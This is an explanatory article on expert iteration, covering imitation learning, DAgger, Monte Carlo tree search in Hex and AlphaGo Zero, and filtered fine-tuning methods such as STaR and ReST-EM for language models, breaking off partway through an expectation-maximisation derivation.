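# Expert iteration: learning by imitating an expert that keeps improving

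## Imitation learning and the limit set by a fixed expert

Expert iteration is a machine learning method in which a model learns by copying an expert, and the expert improves as the model does. It extends imitation learning, an older practice that trains a model on a record of an expert's actions. The expert may be a person, or a program that chooses well but slowly. Copying is a fast and stable way to learn. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, attribute this to the absence of exploration, since a learner with demonstrations does not have to find good behaviour by trial and error. However, imitation learning rewards the model only for matching the expert, not for surpassing it, so a model that perfectly copies a bad player plays just as badly.

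### States, actions, policies and values

In a racing game, a kart has two bends ahead. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the kart's position on the track. An *action* is a choice open to the driver, such as steering left or right. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward* is a number that scores the outcome, such as 1 if the kart gets round both bends and 0 if it leaves the track.

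The *value* of a state is the average reward from following the policy onward from there. If a policy steers correctly at each bend with probability 0.9, the value at the start is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the value at the second bend is 0.9. The value of an action is the average reward from taking it and then following the policy. At the first bend, steering correctly has value 0.9 and steering off the track has value 0. Much of the theory uses costs instead of rewards, which only flips the sign.

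For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability distribution over next tokens.

### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning on recorded pairs of states and expert actions to train a policy to predict the action from the state. The usual training objective is the log loss, the sum of −log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action a in state s. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, traces the field back to Dean Pomerleau's 1989 work, in which a small neural network learned to turn coarse camera images into steering angles and drove a vehicle called NavLab. Language models start out the same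 way. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that next-token prediction is a special case of behavioural cloning.

Bagnell also describes how cloning goes wrong, using a racing game in which the learner maps the screen image to a steering angle. The kart soon drives off the road because each steering decision changes the next image the learner receives. A small error eventually takes the kart away from the middle of the road. The expert rarely drove near the edge, so the image is now unlike almost everything in the training data. The next decision is therefore likely to be worse, and the kart drifts further. This happens even though a linear predictor is adequate for the task and the error on held-out data is close to the error on the training data, and more data does not help. In ordinary supervised learning,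 such as classifying X-rays, a wrong prediction does not change the next input.

This is *compounding error*, which Ross and Bagnell (2010) bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. If a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and a copy disagrees with its expert with probability ε on the states the expert visits, then the copy's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most εT².

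Where does the square come from? Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a quick argument. The copy makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). Suppose the worst, that it is lost from then on and pays the full cost on all T − t + 1 remaining steps. Adding up over t gives

Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (T − t + 1) ≤ min(T, εT²).

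One factor of T counts the chances to slip, and the other counts the steps that a slip can ruin.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, so a copy that agrees with its expert 99.9% of the time may still lose a tenth of everything at stake. The sum itself is about 4.9, because a first mistake has, on average, only about half the run left to affect. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the bound to 40.

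### DAgger

When the learner reaches states the expert never visited, the natural remedy is to ask the expert what it would do there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Its simplest form works as follows.

1. The expert performs the task, and a first learner trains on the record.
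2. The learner takes over and acts. At every state it reaches, the expert names the action they would have chosen. The algorithm records this action without executing it, so the learner carries on into the consequences of its own mistakes.
3. The new pairs of states and expert actions join all the data from earlier rounds.
4. A new learner trains on the whole pool, and the process returns to step 2.

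After the last round, the user keeps the learner that did best in validation. The pooling in step 3 stops later learners from forgetting situations that earlier ones had learned to handle.

The guarantee comes from online learning theory. Each new learner is the policy that would have done best on all the data so far. For suitable loss functions, the average loss of such a sequence approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Each round's data come from the states the current learner visits, so a low average loss means that at least one learner in the sequence does well on the states it reaches itself.

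To turn this into a cost, let ε now be the chance of disagreement on the *learner's own* states. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Ross and Bagnell's square then disappears: the extra cost is at most uTε. The proof swaps the expert for the learner one step at a time. A swap adds cost only when the two disagree, and then adds at most u. (DAgger itself carries a further term, which shrinks as the rounds go on.)

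If the expert can recover from any single mistake at a cost of about 1, then u = 1, and for T = 100 and ε = 0.001 the bound on the extra cost is 0.1, compared with 10 for cloning. If recovery costs 5, the bound is 0.5. If the expert cannot recover from some mistakes, u may be as large as T, and the bound is then 10, the same as for cloning.

The hundredfold gap should be interpreted carefully, because the two ε's are different quantities. A learner may easily match the expert on laps down the middle of the road but find it much harder to do so on a pool that includes every kind of near-crash. Bagnell concludes that either the pooled problem becomes too hard to fit with error ε, or some learner in the sequence makes only about Tε mistakes.

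DAgger's gains were large in two video games. Ross and colleagues first tested it on a kart game with a human expert, adding one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after fifteen it never did. The cloned driver kept falling however much data it had, three or four times a lap by Bagnell's account. In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching one, so the data held no examples of getting unstuck. DAgger's learners ran into those obstacles in early rounds, collected labels there, and ended up covering about 3,000 units of a stage about 4,250 long. The benefit was modest on handwriting recognition, where an earlier guess affects only a small part of the next input.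 DAgger got 85.5% of characters right, against 83.6% for cloning.

Rajaraman and colleagues later proved that querying the expert gives no advantage in the worst case, because on some problems no algorithm avoids the factor of T². Foster and colleagues reached a more favorable result for cloning. They argue that the log loss scores whole recorded runs, so it directly controls the chance that the copy departs from the expert at any point in a run. For a deterministic expert, the number of demonstrations needed then grows in proportion to T rather than T². The εT² bound still describes how much a given error per step can lower performance, but cloning needs fewer demonstrations than the bound had suggested.

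This result assumes that the model uses the same parameters at every step and can represent the expert exactly. If it can't represent the expert exactly, the errors grow with length again. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that no objective that sums losses over tokens can avoid this growth, including those used in interactive methods like DAgger.

So how much DAgger helps depends on the task and the model. Robotics still relies on DAgger, which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes as a standard method for reducing compounding errors. Its main drawback is the expert time it requires, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) covers variants that need less. ThriftyDAgger, for example, requests expert input only in states that look unfamiliar or risky.

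### Why the expert stays the reference point

DAgger helps the learner copy the expert more accurately, but the learner is still limited by how good the expert is. Every label is the expert's choice, so more rounds teach the learner what the expert would do in more situations, including ones the expert would never reach, but not whether a better choice existed. The bounds also compare the learner's cost with the expert's, and as ε goes to 0 they guarantee only that the learner does no worse than the expert. Foster and colleagues stress that the expert in these theorems can be any policy, even a bad one.

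An imitator can still outperform its expert by luck, or because it averages out an inconsistent expert's mistakes. Some learners provably outperform their expert, but they use reward information that plain imitation does not.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, report results from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their expert was Monte Carlo tree search, a program that chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game. They trained a neural network on 100,000 of the expert's moves, then used DAgger to add three more batches of the same size. The extra data made the network clearly stronger, by 120 points on the Elo scale used in chess. The final network won 87 of 162 games against the expert, or 54%, a result that equal players could easily produce by chance.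 The network now played far faster than the expert at roughly the same strength, and DAgger could not improve it further. Anthony and colleagues observe that expert iteration, in the version that pools its data, is DAgger plus a step that improves the expert.

### Entropy, KL divergence and pass@k

To improve on an expert, a learner has to find better actions than the ones it usually takes, and it can only find them if it sometimes tries them. So the variety of a policy's behaviour matters as well as its average score.

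*Entropy* measures that variety. In a state s, it is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over the possible actions a. A policy that splits evenly between two actions has entropy log 2, or about 0.69. One that picks the first action 99% of the time has entropy 0.056, and one that always picks the same action has entropy 0. For language models, *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages the entropy of the next-token distribution over the positions in each response, then over prompts and sampled responses.

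*KL divergence* measures how far apart two distributions are: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a)). It is 0 only when P and Q are the same, and the order matters. Let P be the 99-to-1 policy and Q the even split. Then KL(P‖Q) is about 0.64, while KL(Q‖P) is about 1.61, because P gives a probability of only 0.01 to an action that Q takes half the time. Cloning with the log loss is equivalent to minimising KL(expert‖copy), which heavily penalises a copy for giving almost no probability to an action the expert takes. Researchers also add a KL term to other kinds of training to keep a model close to where it started.

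*pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n samples, counting the c correct ones, and computing

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct sample out of four, the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Plugging the observed rate of 0.25 into the simpler formula would give 0.44, and that shortcut runs too low on average. Their model Codex, an early code-writing system, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. They also found that the best sampling temperature, a setting that makes outputs more varied as it rises, was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for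 pass@100 in one of their smaller models.

A policy that produces more varied attempts can have lower first-try accuracy. For example, given two problems, a varied policy might solve each with probability 0.3 per attempt, while a narrow policy always solves the first and never solves the second.

| Policy | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.997 |
| Narrow | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

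Training that turned the varied policy into the narrow one would raise pass@1 from 0.30 to 0.50 but cut pass@16 from nearly 1 to 0.50. This would look like progress on any leaderboard that allows a single attempt. But the policy would never solve the second problem, however many times it was sampled, so further training would have no correct answers to that problem to learn from.

Something like this happens in real training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. More recent results are mixed. In *Ring-Zero* (2026),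 pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning raised pass@256 for some combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it for others, and the average fell slightly.

Expert iteration trains an apprentice to imitate an expert, then uses the apprentice to build a stronger expert, for instance by having it guide a search or by keeping only its outputs that pass a check. The method then repeats both steps with the new expert.

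## The expert iteration algorithm and its results in board games

Anthony and colleagues designed expert iteration for problems where no good expert exists at the start. The method begins with an apprentice, which may be untrained, and an expert built on top of it. Each round has four steps.

1. The latest apprentice plays against itself, and the algorithm collects positions from those games.
2. The expert searches from each position and labels it, for instance with the move it would play.
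3. A new apprentice trains to predict the labels.
4. The new apprentice goes into the search as a guide, which produces a new expert. This is the improvement step.

The search finds strong moves slowly, one position at a time. The network generalises from those positions to ones that no search has covered, and it runs fast enough for the next search to use it thousands of times. Most deep reinforcement learning uses only a network, both to discover good plans and to generalise them.

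The improvement in each round depends on how much stronger the expert is than the apprentice it was built from, and on how closely the next apprentice matches that expert. If search adds 300 Elo points to an apprentice and the new apprentice recovers two thirds of the difference, the round gains 200 points. The expert's advantage limits what the next apprentice can gain by imitation, so even perfect imitation gains nothing if search adds nothing. With a fixed amount of computing time, a longer search makes a better expert but yields fewer labels for training the next apprentice.

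The steps above describe the *batch* version, which discards its data after every round and trains the next apprentice from scratch. The *online* version keeps the old labels and adds a smaller number of new ones each round, so the expert improves more often. It differs from DAgger only in step 4, which updates the expert. As a result, its pooled data include labels from older, weaker experts, a problem that DAgger doesn't have.

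### Monte Carlo tree search

The usual expert is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which estimates how good a move is by playing out many games from it. It keeps a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. For each move a in each position s, the tree stores n(s,a), the number of simulations that have passed through the move, and r(s,a), the total reward from those simulations. One simulation goes like this:

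1. Starting at the root, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each position until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. It adds that position to the tree.
3. It plays random moves for both sides until the game ends. This is the *rollout*.
4. It adds the result to the totals of every move on the path.

When the simulations run out, the program plays the move it has visited most. The score in step 1 is usually the UCT formula (upper confidence bounds for trees):

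UCT(s,a) = r(s,a)/n(s,a) + c·√(log n(s) / n(s,a)),

where n(s) is the number of visits to the position and c is a constant. The first term is the move's average result so far. The second is large for moves that the search has rarely tried.

For example, in a position with 1,000 visits and c = 0.25, the value that Anthony and colleagues used for plain search, suppose move A has won 60% of 900 simulations. It scores 0.60 + 0.02 = 0.62. Move B has won 50% of 20 simulations and scores 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65, so the search tries B next. If B's win rate is still 50% after 40 visits, its score drops to 0.60 and the search goes back to A.

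Plain MCTS starts every search with no idea which moves are plausible. In 9×9 Hex, the version that Anthony and colleagues studied, there are 81 possible first moves, and random rollouts are a noisy way to tell them apart. The apprentice supplies the missing judgement through a bonus added to the UCT score:

w·π(a|s) / (n(s,a) + 1).

Here π is the apprentice's policy, and tuning gave w = 100. A move with probability 0.5 gets a bonus of 50 before its first visit. Win rates only range from 0 to 1, so the apprentice's policy almost entirely determines where the search goes at first. After 1,000 visits the bonus falls to 0.05, and the simulated results matter far more. The search can therefore recover from the apprentice's mistake about a move if enough simulations remain.

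Anthony and colleagues took the network that had drawn level with plain search after DAgger training and used it to guide the search. The guided search won 97% of games against plain search with the same number of simulations. A reviewer of their paper objected that equal simulations do not take equal time, since consulting a network is slow. The published version reports that the network halved the search speed, but plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against plain search with the original number. The network therefore strengthened the search far more than the loss of speed weakened it.

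### What the apprentice copies

The simplest label is the move that the search chose. Training then uses the ordinary log loss, −log π(a*|s), where a* is the chosen move. Anthony and colleagues proposed using the whole distribution of visits instead, with the loss

−Σ (n(s,a)/n(s))·log π(a|s),

summed over the moves.

For example, suppose a search of 10,000 simulations visits moves A, B and C 5,200, 4,600 and 200 times. One network gives these moves probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The chosen-move loss is 2.30 for both networks, because both give A a probability of 0.1. The visit-count loss is 1.35 for the first network and 2.26 for the second. The search rated B nearly as good as A and C much worse, and only the visit-count loss trains the network on that information.

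This matters in expert iteration for two reasons. First, a network with limited capacity does better to use it on positions where the choice of move is important than on those where the best moves are about equally good. Second, the next search will use the network's probabilities for *all* moves, including those the current expert rejected, so ranking the rejected moves sensibly improves the next expert.

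The Hex experiments suggest that prediction accuracy is a poor guide to an apprentice's strength. The chosen-move network failed to predict the search's move 47.0% of the time and the visit-count network 47.7%, yet the visit-count network was 50 ± 13 Elo stronger, which corresponds to winning about 57% of games between the two. Both networks played their most likely move in this test, so the gap does not come from one of them playing more randomly.

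### Results in Hex

Anthony and colleagues then compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. Both started from the best network trained by imitation. The batch version of expert iteration ran for three rounds of 243,000 expert moves each. One online version added 24,300 moves per round and trained on the latest 243,000. Another kept all its moves and grew its dataset by 10% per round.

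Over five training runs, expert iteration learned stronger policies than REINFORCE, and did so faster. It improved in every round, with little variation between runs. Anthony and colleagues suggest this is because a network trained only against its current opponent can overfit to that opponent's way of playing, whereas a tree search examines several replies to each move before recommending it. The comparison measured time by the number of network evaluations, which leaves out the time spent on random rollouts, so it does not show which method takes less computing time on a given computer.

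Online training clearly beat batch training. The online version that kept all its data did slightly better than the one with a fixed-size buffer, so the old labels seem to have helped overall, even though they came from weaker experts.

In a longer run, they also trained the network to predict the winner from a position. A search with such a *value network* need not rely entirely on random rollouts. They trained it on games between apprentices. Games between experts would have been ideal, but avoiding severe overfitting takes more than 100,000 independent games, and expert games were too slow to play that many. The policy-only run first collected about 550,000 positions, and the combined network then added about 7.4 million expert moves. The combined network ended up well ahead of a policy-only run of equal length.

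In this run, the loop also produced players stronger than its first expert, which DAgger could not do with its fixed expert. Later apprentices, playing without search, comfortably beat the search experts from earlier in training.

The final test was against MoHex 1.0, from a series of programs that had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. MoHex uses a hand-made theorem prover to discard provably inferior moves, while expert iteration started with only the rules. Its search ran 10,000 simulations per move in about 0.3 seconds.

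| MoHex 1.0 setting | Games won by expert iteration |
|---|---|
| 10,000 simulations per move | 75.3% |
| 100,000 simulations per move | 59.3% |
| 4 seconds per move, with its endgame solver running in parallel | 55.6% |

The training curves were still rising when the run stopped. However, the result holds only for a 9×9 board and an old opponent, MoHex 1.0. Anthony and colleagues could not obtain an installable version of MoHex 2.0, which is about 250 Elo stronger than 1.0 on an 11×11 board. They conclude that their program was competitive with the best search programs for Hex, but they could not say whether it was better.

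### AlphaGo Zero

A team at DeepMind independently developed the same algorithm and applied it to Go with about 100,000 times as much training computation. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting program, AlphaGo Zero. It started from random play, and after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

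A single network outputs both a probability for each move and a value v for the position. There are no rollouts, so the search relies entirely on v to judge new positions. At each step it follows the move with the highest

Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Here Q is the average value the search has found after the move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N counts visits. The formula is called PUCT. As in Hex, the network learns to match the visit counts.

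AlphaGo Zero trains v to predict the winner of games in which the full search chose every move for both sides, so v estimates the strength of a position under expert play. The Hex project did not use such targets because they required too much computation. AlphaGo Zero's training positions also come from these search-played games, whereas in Hex they came from games between apprentices. DAgger's argument for collecting the learner's own states therefore applies less directly to AlphaGo Zero, though its network is normally used inside a search rather than to play alone.

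AlphaGo Zero also required each new network to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one, with both using search, before it could generate training data. The margin above 50% guards against promoting a network that was merely lucky. Anthony and colleagues found no need for such a test in Hex, where it would have required too much computation anyway. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes DeepMind's AlphaZero, which soon dropped the test and instead updates one network continually, always playing with the latest version. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against the chess program Stockfish, and won 60 of 100 Go games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero. So expert iteration can work without the test, at least when the rules of the game determine the winner.

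The Go results also illustrate the limit of imitating a fixed expert, in this case human players, and what the loop adds. Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict human players' moves. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network ever did, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

The other result concerns the gap between apprentice and expert. After a longer run of 40 days with a larger network, the network alone had a rating of 3,055 Elo, slightly below the first AlphaGo, which used search and beat the European champion. With search, the network had a rating of 5,185. A player rated just 200 points higher than an opponent wins about three games in four, so the apprentice still had much to learn from its expert.

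### Keeping every move available

A search guided by its apprentice may miss moves that the apprentice overlooks. This risk is small in the Hex program because the ordinary UCT term is infinite for an unvisited move. The search therefore tries every move at the root at least once, and the apprentice never learns to disregard a move completely.

PUCT gives no such guarantee, because it multiplies the whole exploration term by P. Suppose that c = 1, the search has made 1,600 simulations, and the network gives some move a probability of 0.0001. The move's exploration term is 0.0001 × 40 = 0.004. If the highest-scoring move has a score of about 0.11, the search never tries the low-probability move. That move's visit count is then 0 even if it is the best move available, so the network learns to give it a still lower probability, and the next search is less likely to try it.

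AlphaGo Zero breaks this circle with random noise at the root of each search. It replaces the network's probability p for each move with

P = 0.75·p + 0.25·η,

where η comes from a Dirichlet distribution, a way of drawing a random set of probabilities that sum to 1. The setting used, 0.03, concentrates each draw on a small number of moves. If the neglected move happens to draw η = 0.2, its P rises from 0.0001 to about 0.05, and its exploration term from 0.004 to 2. The search now has to look at it. If the move turns out to be bad, with a value of −0.5, the search gives up on it after about three visits. If it turns out to be good, Q takes over and the visits accumulate.

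For the first 30 moves of each game, AlphaGo Zero also picks moves at random in proportion to their visit counts, so that the games differ. AlphaZero later scaled the noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) still uses root noise, random choice among the visited moves and visit-count targets. Its searches grow from 300 to 800 visits during training.

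However, most of the moves that noise promotes are bad, and their visits are included in the training target, so the apprentice learns to imitate the expert's exploration as well as the moves it found to be good. In the example above, three visits out of 1,600 amount to a probability of about 0.002, twenty times what the network assigned to the move before.

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, separated exploration from the training target in a program called KataGo. Once a move at the root has received any visit, KataGo guarantees it at least √(k·P·N) visits, where P includes the noise, N is the total number of visits so far and k is a constant. With k = 2, the neglected move would get about 13 visits instead of three, enough to evaluate it more fairly. Before training, KataGo prunes from the target any visits that a move received only because of the noise or the guarantee,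 so the search can explore more without the apprentice copying the exploration.

Root noise and early random moves mostly vary the openings of games, so positions deep in a game get less variety. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out this problem and proposes Go-Exploit, which starts many games from an archive of interesting positions instead of the initial one. In Connect Four and 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit learned more than standard AlphaZero from the same amount of play.

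### Search as regularised policy optimisation

Why should a hand-made formula and a pile of visit counts yield a better policy than the network alone? Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the visit counts approximate the solution to a definite problem. The problem is to find the distribution y over moves that maximises

Σ y(a)·Q(a) − λ·KL(π‖y),

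where π is the apprentice's policy and λ is approximately c/√N for a search of N simulations. The first term favours moves with high search values. The second is a penalty for moving away from the apprentice, and it weakens as the search gathers evidence. An improvement step by tree search is therefore a compromise between what the apprentice already believed and what the search has found, and longer searches tip it toward the latter. Researchers had been using such penalties in reinforcement learning without search for years.

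The solution is

y(a) = λ·π(a) / (α − Q(a)),

where α is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give a simple way to understand it. Ignoring the 1 in the denominator of PUCT, this is the distribution of visits at which all moves have equal PUCT scores. The search always visits the move with the highest score, and extra visits shrink that move's exploration term, so the scores draw together over time.

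They illustrate this with two slot machines that pay +1 or −1. One pays +1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, so their average values are 0.2 and −0.2. Starting from an even policy with c = 1, the formula gives the better machine a probability of 0.89 after 100 simulations and 0.988 after 10,000. The worse machine's probability falls roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations, but never reaches 0. Visit-count targets preserve this information about rejected moves.

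The visit counts are only an approximation, and a rough one when there are few simulations. With five simulations, each move's share of the visits must be a multiple of one fifth. A good move found late in the search has no time to build up visits, and the apprentice learns nothing about the value of a move with no visits. Grill and colleagues therefore calculated the exact solution, y, and used it in place of the counts. They tested this in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. With 5 simulations per move, the exact solution did much better, and most of the gain came from using it as the training target. The two methods reached similar levels from about 24 simulations on. The game has at most 18 actions, so visit counts seem to work well once there are enough simulations to try every action about once.

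Frankston and Howard use the same solution at every position in the tree, which lets them evaluate positions in large batches. In Connect Four, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello, their networks matched the quality of networks trained with ordinary AlphaZero in about a third of the time.

With very few simulations, the improvement step may make the policy worse. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. Three moves have values 0, 0 and 1, and the apprentice plays them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its average reward is 0.2. A search with two simulations that tries the two most probable moves finds that both are worth 0, so it picks one of them and gets 0. Adding noise at the root doesn't guarantee improvement either, because it can worsen a policy that was already optimal.

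Their solution is to draw the moves to be searched at random, without repeats, according to the apprentice's probabilities. In the example, two draws include the third move 49% of the time, so the average reward is 0.49 if the search always picks the best move it has found. In general, the method starts from a move that the apprentice could have played and switches to another only if that move has a higher value. To do this, it adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each move's probability. The moves with the highest totals enter the search, and the final choice uses the same random numbers again.

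The training target also changes. It raises the probability of moves whose values are above the policy's average and lowers the probability of moves whose values are below it. It treats unvisited moves as average, so the apprentice doesn't learn to avoid a move merely because the search didn't reach it.

The effect is largest when the search uses few simulations per move. In 9×9 Go, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the new version learned reliably with two. On the 19×19 board with 400 simulations, it matched or exceeded MuZero.

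This method's guarantee assumes that the search values are correct, but in practice they come from a network that is still learning. Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search*, note that a policy that improves according to approximate values may not improve in the real game. If the value network overrates a losing position, the search will favor moves that lead to it, and the apprentice will learn to do the same. AlphaGo Zero corrects such errors by training the value network on the results of finished games, which the rules decide.

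## Expert iteration in language models

Some language tasks have a test of success almost as clear as the rules that decide who wins a game. An answer key shows whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right, and a proof checker shows whether a formal proof is valid. Expert iteration in language models usually relies on such a test instead of a tree search. The model writes several complete outputs and trains on those that pass.

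The expert is the model conditioned on the checker accepting its output. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model writes output y for problem x, and let p be the total probability of the outputs the checker would accept. The expert gives each accepted output probability π(y|x)/p and every rejected output probability 0.

This expert samples from the apprentice model until an answer passes, which takes 1/p attempts on average, where p is the apprentice's chance of passing on a single attempt. If p = 0.25, the apprentice succeeds a quarter of the time, while the expert always succeeds but needs about four attempts. If p = 0.001, the expert needs about 1,000. If p = 0, no answer ever passes, so the apprentice has nothing to imitate.

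Unlike tree search, which labels every move, this kind of checker judges only finished outputs, so an accepted solution may contain a useless or mistaken step that the model learns to copy. The checker also needs an answer key, which new questions don't have. AlphaZero can search during a real match, but here the expert is available only on the training problems, and the apprentice has to generalise from them.

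### Filtered fine-tuning

The basic method is filtered fine-tuning, also known as rejection sampling fine-tuning. One round goes like this:

1. The current model writes n outputs for each training problem.
2. The checker scores them, and the algorithm discards the rejected ones.
3. The model trains on the accepted outputs with the ordinary log loss, as if a person had written them.
4. The trained model does the sampling in the next round. Together with the checker, it forms the new expert.

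In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran this loop with four outputs for each of 1,024 problems per round. A 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.6% to 52.3%.

Drawing the same number of samples for every problem tilts the data towards easy problems. With 32 samples each, a problem the model solves 90% of the time yields about 29 accepted outputs, and one it solves 5% of the time yields one or two. A simple remedy is to cap the number of accepted outputs per problem. In *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) instead vary the number of samples per problem, using its acceptance rate and the size of its gradients. Their method converged two to four times faster than uniform sampling.

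### STaR, RAFT and ReST-EM

Three early versions of the method differ mainly in how they sample, what they do with failed problems, and which model they train in each round.

| | STaR (2022) | RAFT (2023) | ReST-EM (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per problem | One | K samples | 32 or 64 samples |
| What goes into training | The attempt, if its answer is right | The highest-scoring sample | Up to 10 correct samples |
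| Problems with no success | A second attempt, with the answer as a hint | The best failure still goes in | Left out |
| Model trained in each round | The original | The current one | The original |

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) taught GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to write out its reasoning before it answers. Given a prompt with a few worked examples, the model makes one attempt at each problem by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. The attempt goes into the training set if its final answer matches the key.

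The model learns nothing from problems it fails, so this loop stops improving it once it solves no new ones. STaR therefore adds the correct answer to the prompt of each failed problem and has the model write reasoning that leads to it. If the reasoning reaches the answer, STaR adds it to the training set without the hint, as though the model had found it unaided. To avoid overfitting, each round fine-tunes the original model, rather than the latest one, on the new set. The batch version of expert iteration in Hex also started each apprentice afresh.

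The expert that STaR imitates is the model combined with the answer key, so it changes whenever the model does. Zelikman and colleagues describe the expert as fixed, presumably because the answer key never changes, but the key is only used to check answers.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions, GPT-J reached 60.0% accuracy when trained to answer directly, 68.8% with STaR but no hints, and 72.5% with STaR and hints. A version of GPT-3 thirty times larger, also trained to answer directly, reached 73.0%. Hints raised the share of training questions with a usable solution from 69.7% to 86.7%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, training on direct answers gave 5.8% accuracy and STaR without hints gave 10.1%. Adding hints raised that only to 10.7%.

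The main objection to hints is that a model given the answer can reach it by bad reasoning. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues tried hints while developing ReST-EM and saw many more solutions with the right answer but the wrong reasoning. Yao and colleagues found the same. Guessing causes a similar problem on multiple-choice questions, where a random guess is right one time in five.

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) uses a learned reward model as the checker. RAFT samples K responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest score, and continues training the current model on those responses. If the score were 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the chance of keeping a correct response would be pass@K, the chance that at least one of K responses is correct. With K = 8, a model that is right 30% of the time would produce a correct example 94% of the time. Because RAFT ranks responses against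 each other, the scale of the scores doesn't matter, but if all K responses are bad, the model still trains on one of them.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues introduced ReST-EM in *Beyond Human Data* (2023) and applied it to Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 programming problems from the APPS dataset. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which Zelikman and colleagues had found harmful with GPT-J because more of the correct answers came with meaningless reasoning. ReST-EM raised test accuracy on MATH by 5.9 percentage points for a small model and 6.3 for a larger one. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second round lowered the score, probably because the model overfitted to the small set of problems.

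Singh and colleagues also compared restarting from the original model with continuing from the current one. Both did about equally well on APPS, but restarting did much better on HumanEval, a programming benchmark outside the training data. So restarting seems to preserve general ability better.

### Filtering as expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a standard statistical method for fitting a model when some of the data is missing. Here the data contain problems and their answers, but not the reasoning that connects them. Singh and colleagues derived ReST-EM from EM, and Yao and colleagues explicitly treat the reasoning as the missing data.

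The aim is to raise log p, the log of the model's chance of success on a problem. Let q be any distribution over the acceptable outputs. Then, summing over those outputs,

log p = log Σ q(y)·π(y|x)/q(y) ≥ Σ q(y)·log(π(y|x)/q(y)) = −KL(q‖π).

The inequality holds because the log of an average is never less than the average of the logs. EM increases the right-hand side by alternating between two steps.

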